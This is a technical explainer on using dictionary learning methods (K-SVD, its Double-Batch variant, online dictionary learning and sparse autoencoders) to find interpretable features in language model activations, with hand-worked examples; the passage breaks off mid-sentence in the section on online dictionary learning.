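# Classical dictionary learning on neural network activations: K-SVD, online dictionary learning and sparse autoencoders compared

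## What does it mean to learn a dictionary for a network's activations?

Dictionary learning is a family of methods that describe data as sums of a few elementary patterns and learn those patterns from the data. Researchers in neuroscience and signal processing developed it from the 1990s on, largely for images. A small patch of a photograph, for example, becomes a sum of a handful of patterns from a stock of perhaps two hundred. More recently, researchers in mechanistic interpretability have applied the same idea to a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. Their field tries to reverse engineer trained networks into parts that a person can understand, and they hope the learned patterns will turn out to be the concepts the network uses.

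Most of this work uses the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network that learns the patterns by gradient descent. Two older algorithms, K-SVD and online dictionary learning, address nearly the same problem in other ways. It is not obvious in advance which of the three should recover a network's concepts best, or whether their results should match.

### Activations, neurons and superposition

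A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer computes one list per token. This list is called an activation, and we write it as a vector y with d entries. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studies Pythia-70M, a small open language model with d = 512. *DB-KSVD* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) uses Google's Gemma-2-2B, which has d = 2,304. Running such a model over ordinary text yields as many activations as we want to store, and these are the data for dictionary learning.

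The simplest way to read an activation is entry by entry, treating each neuron as a detector for one concept. This sometimes works, but more often a neuron responds in several unrelated contexts, and interpretability researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The problem is worse in the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to, because nothing in the architecture ties its coordinates to concepts. Cunningham and colleagues found that the coordinate that best tracked apostrophes carried different information at different activation strengths.

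Two hypotheses suggest a way around this problem. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents each concept, or feature, as a direction in the space of activations, and an activation is roughly the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength. The superposition hypothesis is that the network represents more features than this space has dimensions. A space of d dimensions holds at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so some features must overlap, and reading one of them picks up a little of the others. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) started from both hypotheses in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, their study of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

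Features can overlap with little loss of information when they are rarely active. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, two features stored in a single number. Each feature is independently on (1) with probability p and off (0) otherwise, and the network stores the first minus the second. A positive value means the first feature is on, and a negative value means the second is on. This readout fails only when both are on and cancel, which happens with probability p². At p = 0.01 it captures about 99% of the variance of each feature. The best linear readout never captures more than half, however small p is, so the scheme needs both rare features and a nonlinear readout.

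Polysemantic neurons are only weak evidence that real networks use superposition. If two features each align with a different neuron and both feature directions are rotated by 45° in the plane of those neurons, each neuron responds to both features. The directions are still perpendicular, though, and rotating them back recovers the features exactly. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in trained networks comes from superposition and how much from other causes, such as rotation. They also review cases that challenge the linear hypothesis itself. For example, some models represent the days of the week as a circle in a plane, which no single direction can capture.

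Older tools such as principal component analysis and independent component analysis return at most d directions. That would at least be enough directions if features never outnumbered dimensions, but with superposition we need a method that can return more than d.

### The model y ≈ Dx

Dictionary learning assumes that every activation is approximately Dx, where the dictionary D is shared across activations and each activation has its own vector x. D is a matrix with d rows and m columns, and its columns, called atoms, are the candidate feature directions. The dictionary is overcomplete when m exceeds d. The vector x is the activation's sparse code. It has one coefficient per atom, nearly all of them zero, and the nonzero coefficients show which atoms are present and in what amounts.

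A toy example in two dimensions, small enough to check by hand, has three atoms of length one:

a1 = (1, 0), a2 = (0, 1), a3 = (0.6, 0.8).

Suppose the network produces an activation by adding two units of a3 to one unit of a2. The result is y = (1.2, 2.6), and its true code is x = (0, 1, 2).

Two common measures of a code's sparsity are L0 and L1. L0 counts the nonzero coefficients, so the true code has an L0 of 2. L1 sums their absolute values, which here gives 3. The reconstruction error is the squared length of y − Dx, which is zero for the true code. If the code omitted a2 and kept two units of a3, the rebuilt vector would be (1.2, 1.6) and the error would be 1. Over a whole data set, researchers usually report the variance explained, which is one minus the ratio of the total reconstruction error to the total squared distance of the activations from their mean.

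On real models, the approximation is loose. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million atoms. On average, these SAEs described a token's large activation vector with fewer than 300 active atoms. Their reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance, so they may have missed up to 35%.

### Why sparsity is needed

Low reconstruction error alone says almost nothing about whether the atoms are the right ones. Take any invertible m × m matrix M. Since

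Dx = (DM)(M⁻¹x),

the dictionary DM with codes M⁻¹x rebuilds every activation exactly as well as D with codes x. There are infinitely many such matrices, and reconstruction error cannot separate them.

Sparsity can distinguish a dictionary from a rotated version of it. With only the atoms a1 = (1, 0) and a2 = (0, 1), the activation (1, 0) has the code (1, 0). Rotating both atoms by 45° gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and the same activation now has the code (0.71, −0.71), with two nonzero coefficients instead of one. If the activations in the data mostly contain one feature at a time, the rotated dictionary needs about twice as many nonzero coefficients to describe them, and a method that favors sparse codes will reject it. Sparsity can't rule out reordering the atoms, flipping the sign of an atom and its coefficients, or stretching an atom and shrinking its coefficients to match. Fixing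 the length of the atoms rules out stretching. The other two changes are harmless, so "recovering the dictionary" always means recovering it up to order and sign.

An overcomplete dictionary has a further ambiguity even when D is known. Because there are more atoms than dimensions, a single vector generally has infinitely many exact codes, which is the starting point of *K-SVD* (Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, 2006). In the toy example, a3 equals 0.6·a1 + 0.8·a2, so every code of the form (1.2 − 0.6t, 2.6 − 0.8t, t) rebuilds y exactly for any number t. Only three of these codes contain a zero.

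| Atoms used | Coefficients | Code x |
|---|---|---|
| a1 and a2 | 1.2 and 2.6 | (1.2, 2.6, 0) |
| a3 and a1 | 3.25 and −0.75 | (−0.75, 0, 3.25) |
| a3 and a2 | 2 and 1 | (0, 1, 2) |

Reconstructing y takes at least two atoms, and any of the three pairs can do it. A limit of two nonzeros therefore cannot identify the pair that generated the activation. It also gives no reason to learn a3, since a1 and a2 already span the plane.

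The example is deliberately extreme because the number of atoms used equals the dimension, and any two atoms that are not parallel span a plane. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, twenty atoms span only a small subspace, and an activation built from a different set of twenty will generally lie outside it. The number of atoms used can then be informative, though how informative depends on how close the atoms lie to one another. Valentin and colleagues describe the sparse problem as only potentially identifiable, since identifiability also depends on the number of samples and the amount of noise.

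### Coding step and dictionary update

Stack n activations side by side in a matrix Y and their codes in a matrix X. In the version that Valentin and colleagues use, the task is to choose D and X so as to

minimise ‖Y − DX‖², with every atom of length one and at most k nonzeros in each code,

where ‖·‖² adds up the squares of all the entries. Both D and X are unknown and they multiply each other, which makes it hard to solve for them together. The classical algorithms alternate. In the coding step they hold D fixed and find a code for each activation. In the dictionary update they hold the codes, or at least the positions of the nonzeros, fixed and improve the atoms. Then they repeat.

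K-means clustering follows the same scheme. It assigns each data point to its nearest centre, moves the centres to fit the points assigned to them, and repeats. Aharon and colleagues treat it as the extreme case of sparse coding, in which each code has a single nonzero coefficient and that coefficient must be one. Dictionary learning generalises k-means by allowing each data point to use several atoms, in any amounts.

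It also makes the coding step much harder. With 4,096 atoms and a limit of 20, there are about 7 × 10⁵³ sets of atoms to choose from, and the general problem of finding the best set is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every instance in reasonable time. Practical methods therefore approximate, and they differ in how:

- K-SVD usually finds codes by matching pursuit, a greedy search that keeps picking the atom best aligned with whatever part of the activation remains unexplained, up to a limit on L0. It then updates the atoms one at a time. For each atom it gathers the activations that use it, subtracts what the other atoms contribute, and fits the atom and its coefficients to the remainder.
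- Online dictionary learning replaces the count with an L1 penalty, which turns the coding step into a lasso problem: minimise half the squared error plus a multiple of L1. Mairal, Bach and colleagues (2009), in *Online Dictionary Learning for Sparse Coding*, exploit the fact that this objective is convex in the codes when D is fixed, and convex in D when the codes are fixed, though not in both at once. Their algorithm takes one activation or a small batch at a time, solves for its code, adds the result to two running sums, and adjusts the atoms from those sums.
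- An SAE does not search for codes at all. It learns a formula that predicts them, and gradient descent improves the formula and the atoms together.

### The sparse autoencoder

The basic SAE has two layers. The first, the encoder, computes the code from the activation:

x = ReLU(Wy + b).

Here W is a matrix with one row per atom, b is a list of m offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of W takes an inner product with y, the offset raises or lowers the result, and the atom is active only if the total is positive. The second layer, the decoder, is the dictionary. It outputs Dx, usually plus a constant vector. Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce

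‖y − ŷ‖² + λ‖x‖₁,

where ŷ is the decoder's output and λ sets the price of a large code. Later designs replace the ReLU or the penalty with something else but keep the two layers.

Halving every coefficient and doubling the length of every atom halves the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction. This is the same stretching as in the earlier argument about M, and each SAE design has to prevent it. Cunningham and colleagues fixed the atoms at length one. They also tied the two layers, using the same vectors as rows of the encoder and as atoms, because they reasoned that the direction used to detect a feature should also be the one that defines it. Templeton and colleagues let the layers differ and multiplied each coefficient in the penalty by the length of its atom, so stretching the atoms doesn't lower the penalty.

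The SAE's architecture makes it differ from the classical algorithms in two ways. ReLU never outputs a negative number, so an SAE of this kind could not produce the code with −0.75 in the table above, whereas standard K-SVD and online dictionary learning allow either sign. The encoder also has to produce each code in one pass, so it cannot revise a coefficient based on which other atoms turn out to be active. Templeton and colleagues call the SAE an approximation of dictionary learning.

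### A short history

In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field learned dictionaries for natural images by alternating gradient steps on the codes and on the atoms. In 1999, Engan and colleagues replaced the slow gradient steps with a greedy or similar pursuit for the codes and an exact least-squares solution for the dictionary. K-SVD followed in 2006, and online dictionary learning, built for training sets of millions of image patches, followed in 2009. Arora and colleagues used sparse coding in 2018 to split word vectors into the separate senses of a word, and Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning to the residual stream of a language model in 2021. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues, and Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used SAEs instead. A post by the Stanford AI Lab quotes the Anthropic team's two reasons for not using the older algorithms: SAEs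 scale easily to very large data sets, and an iterative solver might be "too strong", finding features that the model itself cannot access. The first reason is weaker now because Valentin and colleagues published a version of K-SVD in 2025 that handles millions of activations.

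## How does K-SVD work, and how was it scaled to millions of activations?

K-SVD tries to minimise ‖Y − DX‖² under an L0 constraint that allows at most k nonzeros in each code, with every atom of length one. The user chooses k in advance, and it is the same for every activation. Earlier alternating methods kept all the coefficients fixed while they updated the dictionary. K-SVD differs mainly in updating each atom together with its coefficients.

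Aharon and colleagues named K-SVD by analogy with k-means. K-means computes K means in each iteration, while K-SVD computes K singular value decompositions, one per atom. The capital K is therefore the number of atoms, written m in this report, and is unrelated to the sparsity limit k.

### Matching pursuit

The squared error is a sum over activations, so with D fixed each activation poses its own small problem. K-SVD can use any method that returns a code with a set number of nonzeros. The simplest is matching pursuit, which keeps track of a residual r, the part of the activation that the code does not yet explain:

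1. Set r = y and all coefficients to zero.
2. Compute the inner product of r with every atom, and pick the atom whose inner product c is largest in absolute value.
3. Add c to that atom's coefficient, and subtract c times the atom from r.
4. Return to step 2, and stop when the next pick would bring the number of nonzeros above k.

Subtracting c times a unit-length atom lowers the squared length of r by c². An inner product of −3 therefore lowers it more than one of 2, which is why step 2 ignores the sign. Valentin and colleagues' formula for this step omits the absolute value. Used as written, it would produce codes with hardly any negative coefficients. About half of the coefficients in their experiments on a vision model were negative, so their software evidently uses the absolute value.

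The three-atom example shows how the search can go wrong. The atoms are a1 = (1, 0), a2 = (0, 1) and a3 = (0.6, 0.8), and the activation y = (1.2, 2.6) consists of two units of a3 and one of a2. With a limit of two nonzeros, matching pursuit makes these picks:

| Residual | Inner product with a1 | with a2 | with a3 | Pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 2.6) | 1.2 | 2.6 | 2.8 | a3, coefficient 2.8 |
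| (−0.48, 0.36) | −0.48 | 0.36 | 0 | a1, coefficient −0.48 |

The result is the code (−0.48, 0, 2.8), with a squared error of 0.13. The true code (0, 1, 2) also has two nonzero entries but has no error.

The first pick is correct, but its coefficient is too large by 0.8. The inner product of a2 and a3 is 0.8, so the one unit of a2 in the activation raises the score of a3 by that amount. Subtracting 2.8 units of a3 then removes most of a2 as well, and the remainder lies closer to the a1 axis than to a2. (The printed rule without the absolute value would pick a2 here, which happens to be right, though it would leave a larger error of 0.23. It is the proper rule when codes may not contain negative numbers.)

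Orthogonal matching pursuit also uses least squares after each pick to refit the coefficients of all the atoms chosen so far. In the example it also picks a3 and then a1, but the refit changes their coefficients to 3.25 and −0.75, and the error drops to zero. The atoms are still the wrong ones, but the reconstruction error no longer shows it. The mistake comes from overlap between atoms, which also occurs outside this toy example.

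Refitting also leaves a residual perpendicular to every chosen atom, so the orthogonal version never needs to pick an atom twice, whereas plain matching pursuit may. If a1 and a3 were the only atoms available, plain matching pursuit would pick a3 again with 0.288, then a1, and approach the same 3.25 and −0.75 in ever smaller steps. Picking an atom again doesn't add a nonzero, so it doesn't count against the limit.

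Aharon and colleagues used orthogonal matching pursuit for most of their work. They found that it made the whole algorithm far faster than FOCUSS did, although FOCUSS, which replaces the count of nonzeros with a smoother measure of sparsity, improved the results more per iteration.

### Updating an atom and its coefficients

Once every activation has a code, K-SVD turns to the atoms. Write dⱼ for atom j and Xⱼ for row j of X, which holds that atom's coefficients across all activations. The reconstruction DX is then a sum of m pieces, dⱼXⱼ, one for each atom. To update atom j, the algorithm removes the other pieces from the data:

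Eⱼ = Y − (the sum of dᵢXᵢ over all atoms i other than j).

Each column of Eⱼ is what remains of one activation after subtracting the other atoms' contributions. K-SVD keeps only the columns for activations whose codes already use atom j. Without this restriction, the update would give the atom a small nonzero coefficient on nearly every activation, and the codes would no longer be sparse.

K-SVD then approximates the restricted matrix by a single atom times a row of coefficients. This product is a rank-one matrix, meaning that its columns are all multiples of the same vector. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, from largest to smallest, and the first term, σuvᵀ, is the closest rank-one matrix in squared error. The leading left singular vector u becomes the new atom, and σ times the leading right singular vector v gives its new coefficients.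 Since u has length one, the atom needs no rescaling.

A case with two activations is small enough to do by hand. Suppose that atom j is currently (1, 0), that two activations use it with coefficients 2 and 1, and that the other atoms leave (2, 1) and (1, 2) for it to explain. It misses (0, 1) in the first and (0, 2) in the second, for a squared error of 5. The left singular vectors of a matrix E are the eigenvectors of EEᵀ, and here

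E = [2 1; 1 2] and EEᵀ = [5 4; 4 5],

with a semicolon separating the rows. The eigenvalues of EEᵀ are 9 and 1, and the eigenvector for 9 is (0.71, 0.71). This is the new atom. Its inner products with the two columns give the new coefficients, 2.12 and 2.12. Both columns are now approximated by (1.5, 1.5), and the squared error is 1.

Part of that gain comes from updating the coefficients along with the atom. If the coefficients had stayed at 2 and 1, the best vector for the atom would have been (1, 0.8), with an error of 1.8. The method of optimal directions, the 1999 algorithm of Engan and colleagues, also keeps the coefficients fixed while updating the atoms, but it solves for all the atoms at once. K-SVD also uses the updated coefficients when it updates the next atom, and Aharon and colleagues attribute its faster convergence to this.

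Software usually keeps the full residual Y − DX in memory. Atom j's contribution has already been subtracted from this residual, so the program must add dⱼXⱼ back to obtain Eⱼ. Valentin and colleagues write a minus sign here, which contradicts the definition in the original K-SVD paper. In the example, the residual columns are (0, 1) and (0, 2). Adding back 2 and 1 units of (1, 0) gives the correct columns, (2, 1) and (1, 2). Subtracting them gives (−2, 1) and (−1, 2), whose leading singular vector is (0.71, −0.71). That atom is perpendicular to the correct one and would leave an error of 9 even with the best coefficients.

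The sign of the new atom, however, is arbitrary, as in any learned dictionary. An atom for "dog" may therefore point away from dogs and have negative coefficients on pictures of dogs. Before interpreting atoms learned from a vision model, Valentin and colleagues flip the sign of any atom whose nonzero coefficients are negative on average.

The atom updates can't replace the coding step. They change the values of nonzero coefficients, and occasionally set one to zero, but they never assign a new atom to an activation. Repeating the updates alone would limit each activation to the atoms chosen for it in the first coding step.

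If the coding step always found the best code, neither step could increase the error, and the algorithm would settle at a local minimum. Matching pursuit doesn't guarantee this, since a new search can return a worse code than the activation had before. Aharon and colleagues suggest comparing the new code with the best one that uses the old set of atoms and keeping the better of the two, though they never needed this safeguard in their experiments. Poor local minima were more of a problem, and two repairs helped. When few data points used an atom, they replaced it with the data point that the dictionary represented worst, scaled to length one. When two atoms had become nearly parallel, they replaced one of them in the same way.

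### K-means as a special case

If each activation can use only one atom, the columns of Eⱼ are the activations assigned to atom j, because no other atom contributes to them. If the coefficient must also be exactly one and the atom can have any length, the best atom is the mean of those activations, as in k-means. For the columns (2, 1) and (1, 2), the mean is (1.5, 1.5).

If each activation uses only one atom, the atom updates are independent and their order doesn't matter. When an activation uses several atoms, updating one changes the residual that the others are fitted to. This dependence is the main obstacle to running the algorithm on many processors.

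### An early use on word embeddings

Arora, Li and colleagues ran standard K-SVD on word embeddings in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016), the preprint of their 2018 work. A word embedding is a fixed vector that represents a word, trained so that words from similar contexts get similar vectors. Theirs had 300 dimensions and came from a Wikipedia corpus of 3 billion tokens. They wanted to know how a single vector represents all the meanings of a word such as "tie".

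Their theory predicts that the vector of a word with several senses is a weighted sum of the vectors those senses would have as separate words, with weights proportional to how often each sense occurs. They tested this by merging pairs of unrelated words into single artificial words and training new vectors for them. With ten merged pairs, the cosine similarity between predicted and trained vectors was about 0.9. It stayed above 0.7 when the merged words made up about 90% of the vocabulary.

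If that is right, sparse coding should be able to split the vector again. The best settings were about 2,000 atoms and at most five atoms per word. The five atoms for "tie" had these nearest neighbours, among others:

- trousers, blouse, waistcoat
- season, teams, winning
- scoreline, goalless, equaliser
- wires, cables, wiring
- operatic, soprano, mezzo

The last of these is a mistake, and Arora and colleagues say the last atom or two are often wrong. They also explain why a larger limit doesn't help. The atoms chosen for a word tend to point in fairly different directions, so their squared coefficients add up to roughly the squared length of the word's vector. With more atoms, some coefficients must be small, and a small coefficient is hard to tell from noise. Letting the limit vary from word to word was no better than a fixed limit of five.

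Most coefficients were nonnegative, although the algorithm did not require it. Runs from different random starting points produced largely overlapping dictionaries, and merging the duplicates gave a dictionary of about the same size. This was the evidence for choosing 2,000 atoms. Around 100 atoms had no clear meaning.

To check the senses more systematically, Arora and colleagues took 200 ambiguous words and mixed each word's true senses with false ones to make a list of 20. A method built on the atoms picked four senses per word. About 65% of its picks were correct, and it found about 75% of the true senses, similar to the results of non-native English speakers on the same task.

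These vectors differ from activations because a word has the same embedding in every sentence. By the theory just described, that embedding is an average over all the word's uses, so the vector for "tie" contains both the clothing sense and the football sense, although hardly any sentence involves both. A language model's activation for "tie" depends on the surrounding words, so it may already represent only one sense, leaving K-SVD to separate whatever else the model represents at that position. The result shows that K-SVD can find meaningful directions in vectors learned from text, but not whether it can do so in the activations of a modern network.

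The data set was also much smaller. It had one vector per word, or roughly 67,000 vectors if 30,000 merged pairs covered about 90% of the vocabulary.

### Why plain K-SVD is too slow for activations

Aharon and colleagues designed K-SVD for small image patches. Their main experiment on images used 11,000 patches of 64 pixels each and a dictionary of 441 atoms. Valentin and colleagues learned 4,096 or 16,384 atoms from 2.6 million Gemma-2-2B activations, each with 2,304 dimensions.

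Both steps require a lot of computation at this size. Each pick in matching pursuit requires the inner products of a residual with all 4,096 atoms, which takes about 9.4 million multiplications. Making 20 picks for each of 65,536 activations, a fortieth of the data, takes about 12 trillion. The dictionary update then computes 4,096 singular value decompositions, one after another. When k is 20, an atom appears on average in 12,800 of the 2.6 million codes, so each decomposition involves, on average, a 2,304 by 12,800 matrix.

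Earlier researchers had tried to speed up the algorithm. In *Efficient Implementation of the K-SVD Algorithm using Batch Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, Rubinstein, Zibulevsky and Elad replaced the exact SVD with a faster approximation and reorganised orthogonal matching pursuit for the case where many signals share one dictionary. Others ran the computation on several processors or on graphics cards. According to Valentin and colleagues, these versions had run only on data with hundreds of dimensions and tens of thousands of samples.

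*LLM Inference in a Flash!* (2026), a paper on compressing the attention data that language models store as they generate text, still describes K-SVD and the method of optimal directions as often requiring too much computation at this scale. It instead finds the codes with a procedure that has no trained parameters and trains the dictionary by gradient descent.

### Double-Batch K-SVD

Valentin and colleagues presented Double-Batch K-SVD (DB-KSVD) at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. It keeps the two steps of K-SVD but changes their implementation. It is called "double-batch" because it updates a batch of atoms at the same time and processes a batch of activations in each iteration.

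**Precomputed inner products.** Matching pursuit doesn't need the residual itself, only its inner products with the atoms, Dᵀr. When the search subtracts c times atom dⱼ from r, these inner products change by a simple rule:

new Dᵀr = old Dᵀr − c·Dᵀdⱼ.

The vector Dᵀdⱼ is a column of DᵀD, the table of inner products between atoms, which is the same for every activation. In the toy example, the activation's inner products with the atoms start at (1.2, 2.6, 2.8), and the column for a3 is (0.6, 0.8, 1). Subtracting 2.8 times that column gives (−0.48, 0.36, 0), the second row of the matching-pursuit table above, without computing any new inner products.

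DB-KSVD computes DᵀD and the starting values DᵀY once per batch, as two large matrix products. Each pick then requires finding the largest entry and subtracting one vector. For 65,536 activations, 4,096 atoms and k = 20, this reduces the work from about 12 trillion multiplications to under 0.7 trillion. Nearly all the remaining work is matrix multiplication, which modern processors do efficiently. Coding an activation typically takes less than a millisecond, even with a large dictionary.

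**Parallel atom updates.** The original algorithm updates atoms one at a time, and each update uses the results of the one before. Aharon and colleagues also tried computing all the updates in parallel from the same old dictionary and codes. This converged to a worse solution and typically took more than four times as many iterations. When two atoms appear in the same activation, their updates both correct the same error, so together they overcorrect.

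DB-KSVD shuffles the atoms and divides them into groups, with one atom for each available processor thread. The threads update all atoms in a group at once from the current dictionary and codes, then exchange their results so that the next group starts from the new values. Valentin and colleagues used 128 threads, so one pass over 4,096 atoms takes 32 rounds.

If an activation has 20 active atoms, updating every atom at once would change the other 19 along with any given one. With random groups of 128, only about 0.6 other active atoms change with it on average. This is consistent with Valentin and colleagues' observation that grouped updates did not noticeably slow convergence, although the algorithm is no longer mathematically equivalent to K-SVD.

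K-SVD uses only the first singular vector of Eⱼ, so DB-KSVD avoids computing a full SVD. It forms the matrix EⱼEⱼᵀ and looks for its leading eigenvector, as in the hand calculation above. For Gemma-2-2B, this matrix is always 2,304 by 2,304, however many activations use the atom.

An iterative method finds the eigenvector. In its simplest form, it repeatedly multiplies a starting vector by the matrix, and each multiplication stretches the leading direction more than the others. With the matrix [5 4; 4 5], the vector (1, 0) becomes (5, 4) and then (41, 40), which already points almost exactly along (0.71, 0.71). Valentin and colleagues recommend the Lanczos algorithm, a refinement that uses all the intermediate vectors. They ran their benchmark experiments with the closely related Arnoldi method. One more multiplication by Eⱼ gives the coefficients.

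Multiplying by Eⱼᵀ and then Eⱼ in each round avoids forming EⱼEⱼᵀ. This takes fewer operations, but Valentin and colleagues did not find it any better in practice. They suspect that one large matrix product runs efficiently enough to make up for the extra arithmetic.

**Batches of activations.** Each iteration uses a fresh batch of 65,536 activations, so 40 iterations cover the full set of 2.6 million. This limits memory use, though the program still needs about 80 GB with 128 threads. Smaller batches also helped when all the data would have fitted in memory, because the algorithm could complete more iterations in the same time. A batch should still contain ten to a hundred times as many activations as there are dimensions.

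The reconstruction error had mostly levelled off after about 20 batches, or 1.3 million activations, for both dictionary sizes and every value of k that Valentin and colleagues tried. They note that this result comes from one setting and is not a general estimate of how much data the method needs.

Batching also means that each atom's direction is updated using only the activations in the current batch that use it. With 4,096 atoms and k = 20, an average atom has 320 of these. Earlier batches affect the update only through the dictionary they produced, which determines the codes. An atom for a rare feature may be fitted to just a few activations, so its direction could shift considerably from one batch to the next. Online dictionary learning avoids this by carrying running sums across batches.

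### The Matryoshka version

DB-KSVD tends to learn some nearly parallel atoms, especially when k is small. Aharon and colleagues removed such atoms directly. Valentin and colleagues instead borrowed a structure from Matryoshka SAEs, a 2025 design by Bussmann and colleagues.

Matryoshka DB-KSVD divides the dictionary into groups of increasing size. For 4,096 atoms, the groups have 256, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 atoms. Each group gets an equal share of the nonzeros, so with k = 20 each may use four. In each iteration, the algorithm runs the coding step and the dictionary update with the first group alone. It then subtracts that group's reconstruction from the activations, fits the second group to what is left, and repeats this for the remaining groups.

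In a batch of 65,536 activations, with four nonzeros per activation in each group, each atom in the first group of 256 is used by about 1,000 activations on average, compared with 128 for each atom in the last group of 2,048. The early atoms therefore have to capture common patterns, and the later ones can add detail. An atom that duplicates one from an earlier group can reduce the error only slightly, because the algorithm has already subtracted most of that direction. The groups are used only during training. Afterwards, a single matching pursuit over the whole dictionary finds the codes, and Valentin and colleagues found this sufficient.

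### Cost and running time

For a batch of n activations, one iteration of DB-KSVD takes on the order of

dm(m + n) + d²(kn + m)

operations. The first term comes from the precomputed inner products and the second from the atom updates. If the number of atoms and the batch size both grow in proportion to d, and k stays small, the total grows as d³. A model with twice as many dimensions then needs about eight times as much computation per iteration. The matrix products in an SAE grow at the same rate under these assumptions, so the formula alone gives neither method an advantage.

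Valentin and colleagues timed one iteration on 65,536 Gemma-2-2B activations and compared it with plain K-SVD. The last column follows from their figures.

| Atoms | k | DB-KSVD, processors only | DB-KSVD with a graphics card | Plain K-SVD (estimated) | Speed-up, processors only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 20 | 5.5 s | 11.4 s | 18 hours | 12,000 |
| 4,096 | 40 | 10.9 s | 24.0 s | 28 hours | 9,000 |
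| 4,096 | 80 | 338 s | 486 s | 44 hours | 470 |
| 16,384 | 20 | 17.1 s | 23.2 s | 21 hours | 4,300 |
| 16,384 | 40 | 21.5 s | 31.8 s | 36 hours | 6,000 |
| 16,384 | 80 | 42.0 s | 72.8 s | 72 hours | 6,200 |

A full run on the 2.6 million activations with 4,096 atoms and k = 20 takes about 8 minutes, compared with an estimated 30 days or more for plain K-SVD. Forty iterations at the speed in the table would take less than 4 minutes. The table gives the fastest of five trials, which may explain part of the difference between this figure and the 8 minutes.

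The speed-up is far smaller for 4,096 atoms and k = 80. With 4,096 atoms, doubling k from 40 to 80 makes an iteration take about 30 times as long, compared with twice as long for 16,384 atoms. Valentin and colleagues attribute this to the width of Eⱼ. With fewer atoms and more nonzeros, each atom appears in more activations, which widens Eⱼ until handling it becomes the bottleneck.

The graphics card didn't speed up training at this batch size, although the comparison isn't exact because the card was in a machine with fewer processors. It did help with batches of about one million activations, where an iteration with 4,096 atoms and k = 20 took 185 seconds with the card and 1,428 seconds without it. Valentin and colleagues estimate that 40 iterations with batches of this size, covering about 42 million activations, would take about 3 hours and 15 minutes for 4,096 atoms and 7 hours and 15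 minutes for 16,384.

The 30-day figure is extrapolated from a smaller problem, as the Stanford AI Lab post also states. It is also for the 2006 version of K-SVD, which Rubinstein and colleagues had already made faster. The gain over the best earlier version is therefore probably smaller, but Valentin and colleagues give no timings that would show by how much. The 8-minute running time does not depend on the 30-day estimate, and it is enough to show that K-SVD is now practical for a model with 2,304 dimensions.

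## How does online dictionary learning work, and where has it been tried on activations?

Online dictionary learning works through the data in batches, as DB-KSVD does, but it also keeps a compressed record of everything it has processed. Mairal, Bach and colleagues (2009), in *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding*, describe the algorithm in full and prove that it converges. It looks for a dictionary that minimises the average, over activations, of

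½‖y − Dx‖² + λ‖x‖₁, with every atom of length at most one,

where x is the best code for y. A larger λ gives sparser codes, but no formula converts λ into a number of nonzeros, so users have to find a suitable value by trial. The average is meant to cover all the activations the model could produce, not just the ones in the training set. Mairal and colleagues therefore see little point in minimising the training error precisely.

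Each iteration has three steps:

1. Draw a small batch of activations and find the code of each by solving the lasso with D fixed.
2. Add the codes to two running sums, A = Σxxᵀ and B = Σyxᵀ.
3. Update the atoms one after another, using only A, B and the current dictionary.

### Solving the lasso

We can check whether a code x solves the lasso from the residual r = y − Dx. Its inner product with each active atom must have absolute value λ and the same sign as the atom's coefficient. Its inner product with each inactive atom must have absolute value at most λ.

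Least-angle regression (LARS), the solver that Mairal and colleagues chose, uses these conditions to follow the solution as λ falls from a large value. In the earlier toy example, the atoms are a1 = (1, 0), a2 = (0, 1) and a3 = (0.6, 0.8), and the activation y = (1.2, 2.6) has inner products of 1.2, 2.6 and 2.8 with them. As long as λ is above 2.8, the code is all zeros. Below 2.8, a3 becomes active with coefficient 2.8 − λ. When λ reaches 1.8, this coefficient is 1 and the residual's inner products with a2 and a3 are both 1.8, so a2 becomes active too. From there on the solution is

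x = (0, 1 − λ/1.8, 2 − λ/1.8).

The residual's inner product with a1 is then always λ/3, so a1 stays out. At λ = 0.36 the code is (0, 0.8, 1.8). These are the atoms that generated the activation, although the L1 penalty has made each coefficient 0.2 too small. Matching pursuit picked a3 and a1 instead, because it gave a3 a coefficient of 2.8 in one go. LARS stops favouring a3 as soon as a2 fits the residual equally well. (With other atoms the lasso can also choose wrongly.)

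Simpler lasso solvers adjust one coefficient at a time. Mairal and colleagues found them efficient when atoms overlap little but much slower when atoms overlap a lot, as learned atoms usually do. LARS was at least as fast, more accurate, and needed no arbitrary stopping rule.

FISTA, the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, adjusts all the coefficients together. Each step computes

new x = S(q + ηDᵀ(y − Dq)).

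Here q is the current code pushed a little further in the direction of its last change, which speeds up convergence, and η is the step size. The function S, called soft thresholding, moves every entry towards zero by ηλ and sets it to zero if it would cross. The step size must not exceed one over the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD, which is 2 in the example, so η can be 0.5. With λ = 0.36 and a starting code of zero, the gradient part gives (0.6, 1.3, 1.4), and soft thresholding subtracts 0.18 from each entry to give (0.42, 1.12, 1.22), so all three atoms are active. The next step gives (0.26, 1.19, 1.26), and further steps remove a1 and converge to (0, 0.8, 1.8), the same code that LARS finds.

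In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) stress this ability to drop an atom and bring it back later, since matching pursuit cannot remove a bad pick. They say FISTA usually takes 100 to 300 steps. With 16,384 atoms and the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, each step takes about 75 million multiplications using dense matrix products. A hundred steps therefore take about 200 times as much computation as one pass through an SAE's encoder.

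### What the running sums remember

With the codes fixed, the total squared error over all past activations expands to

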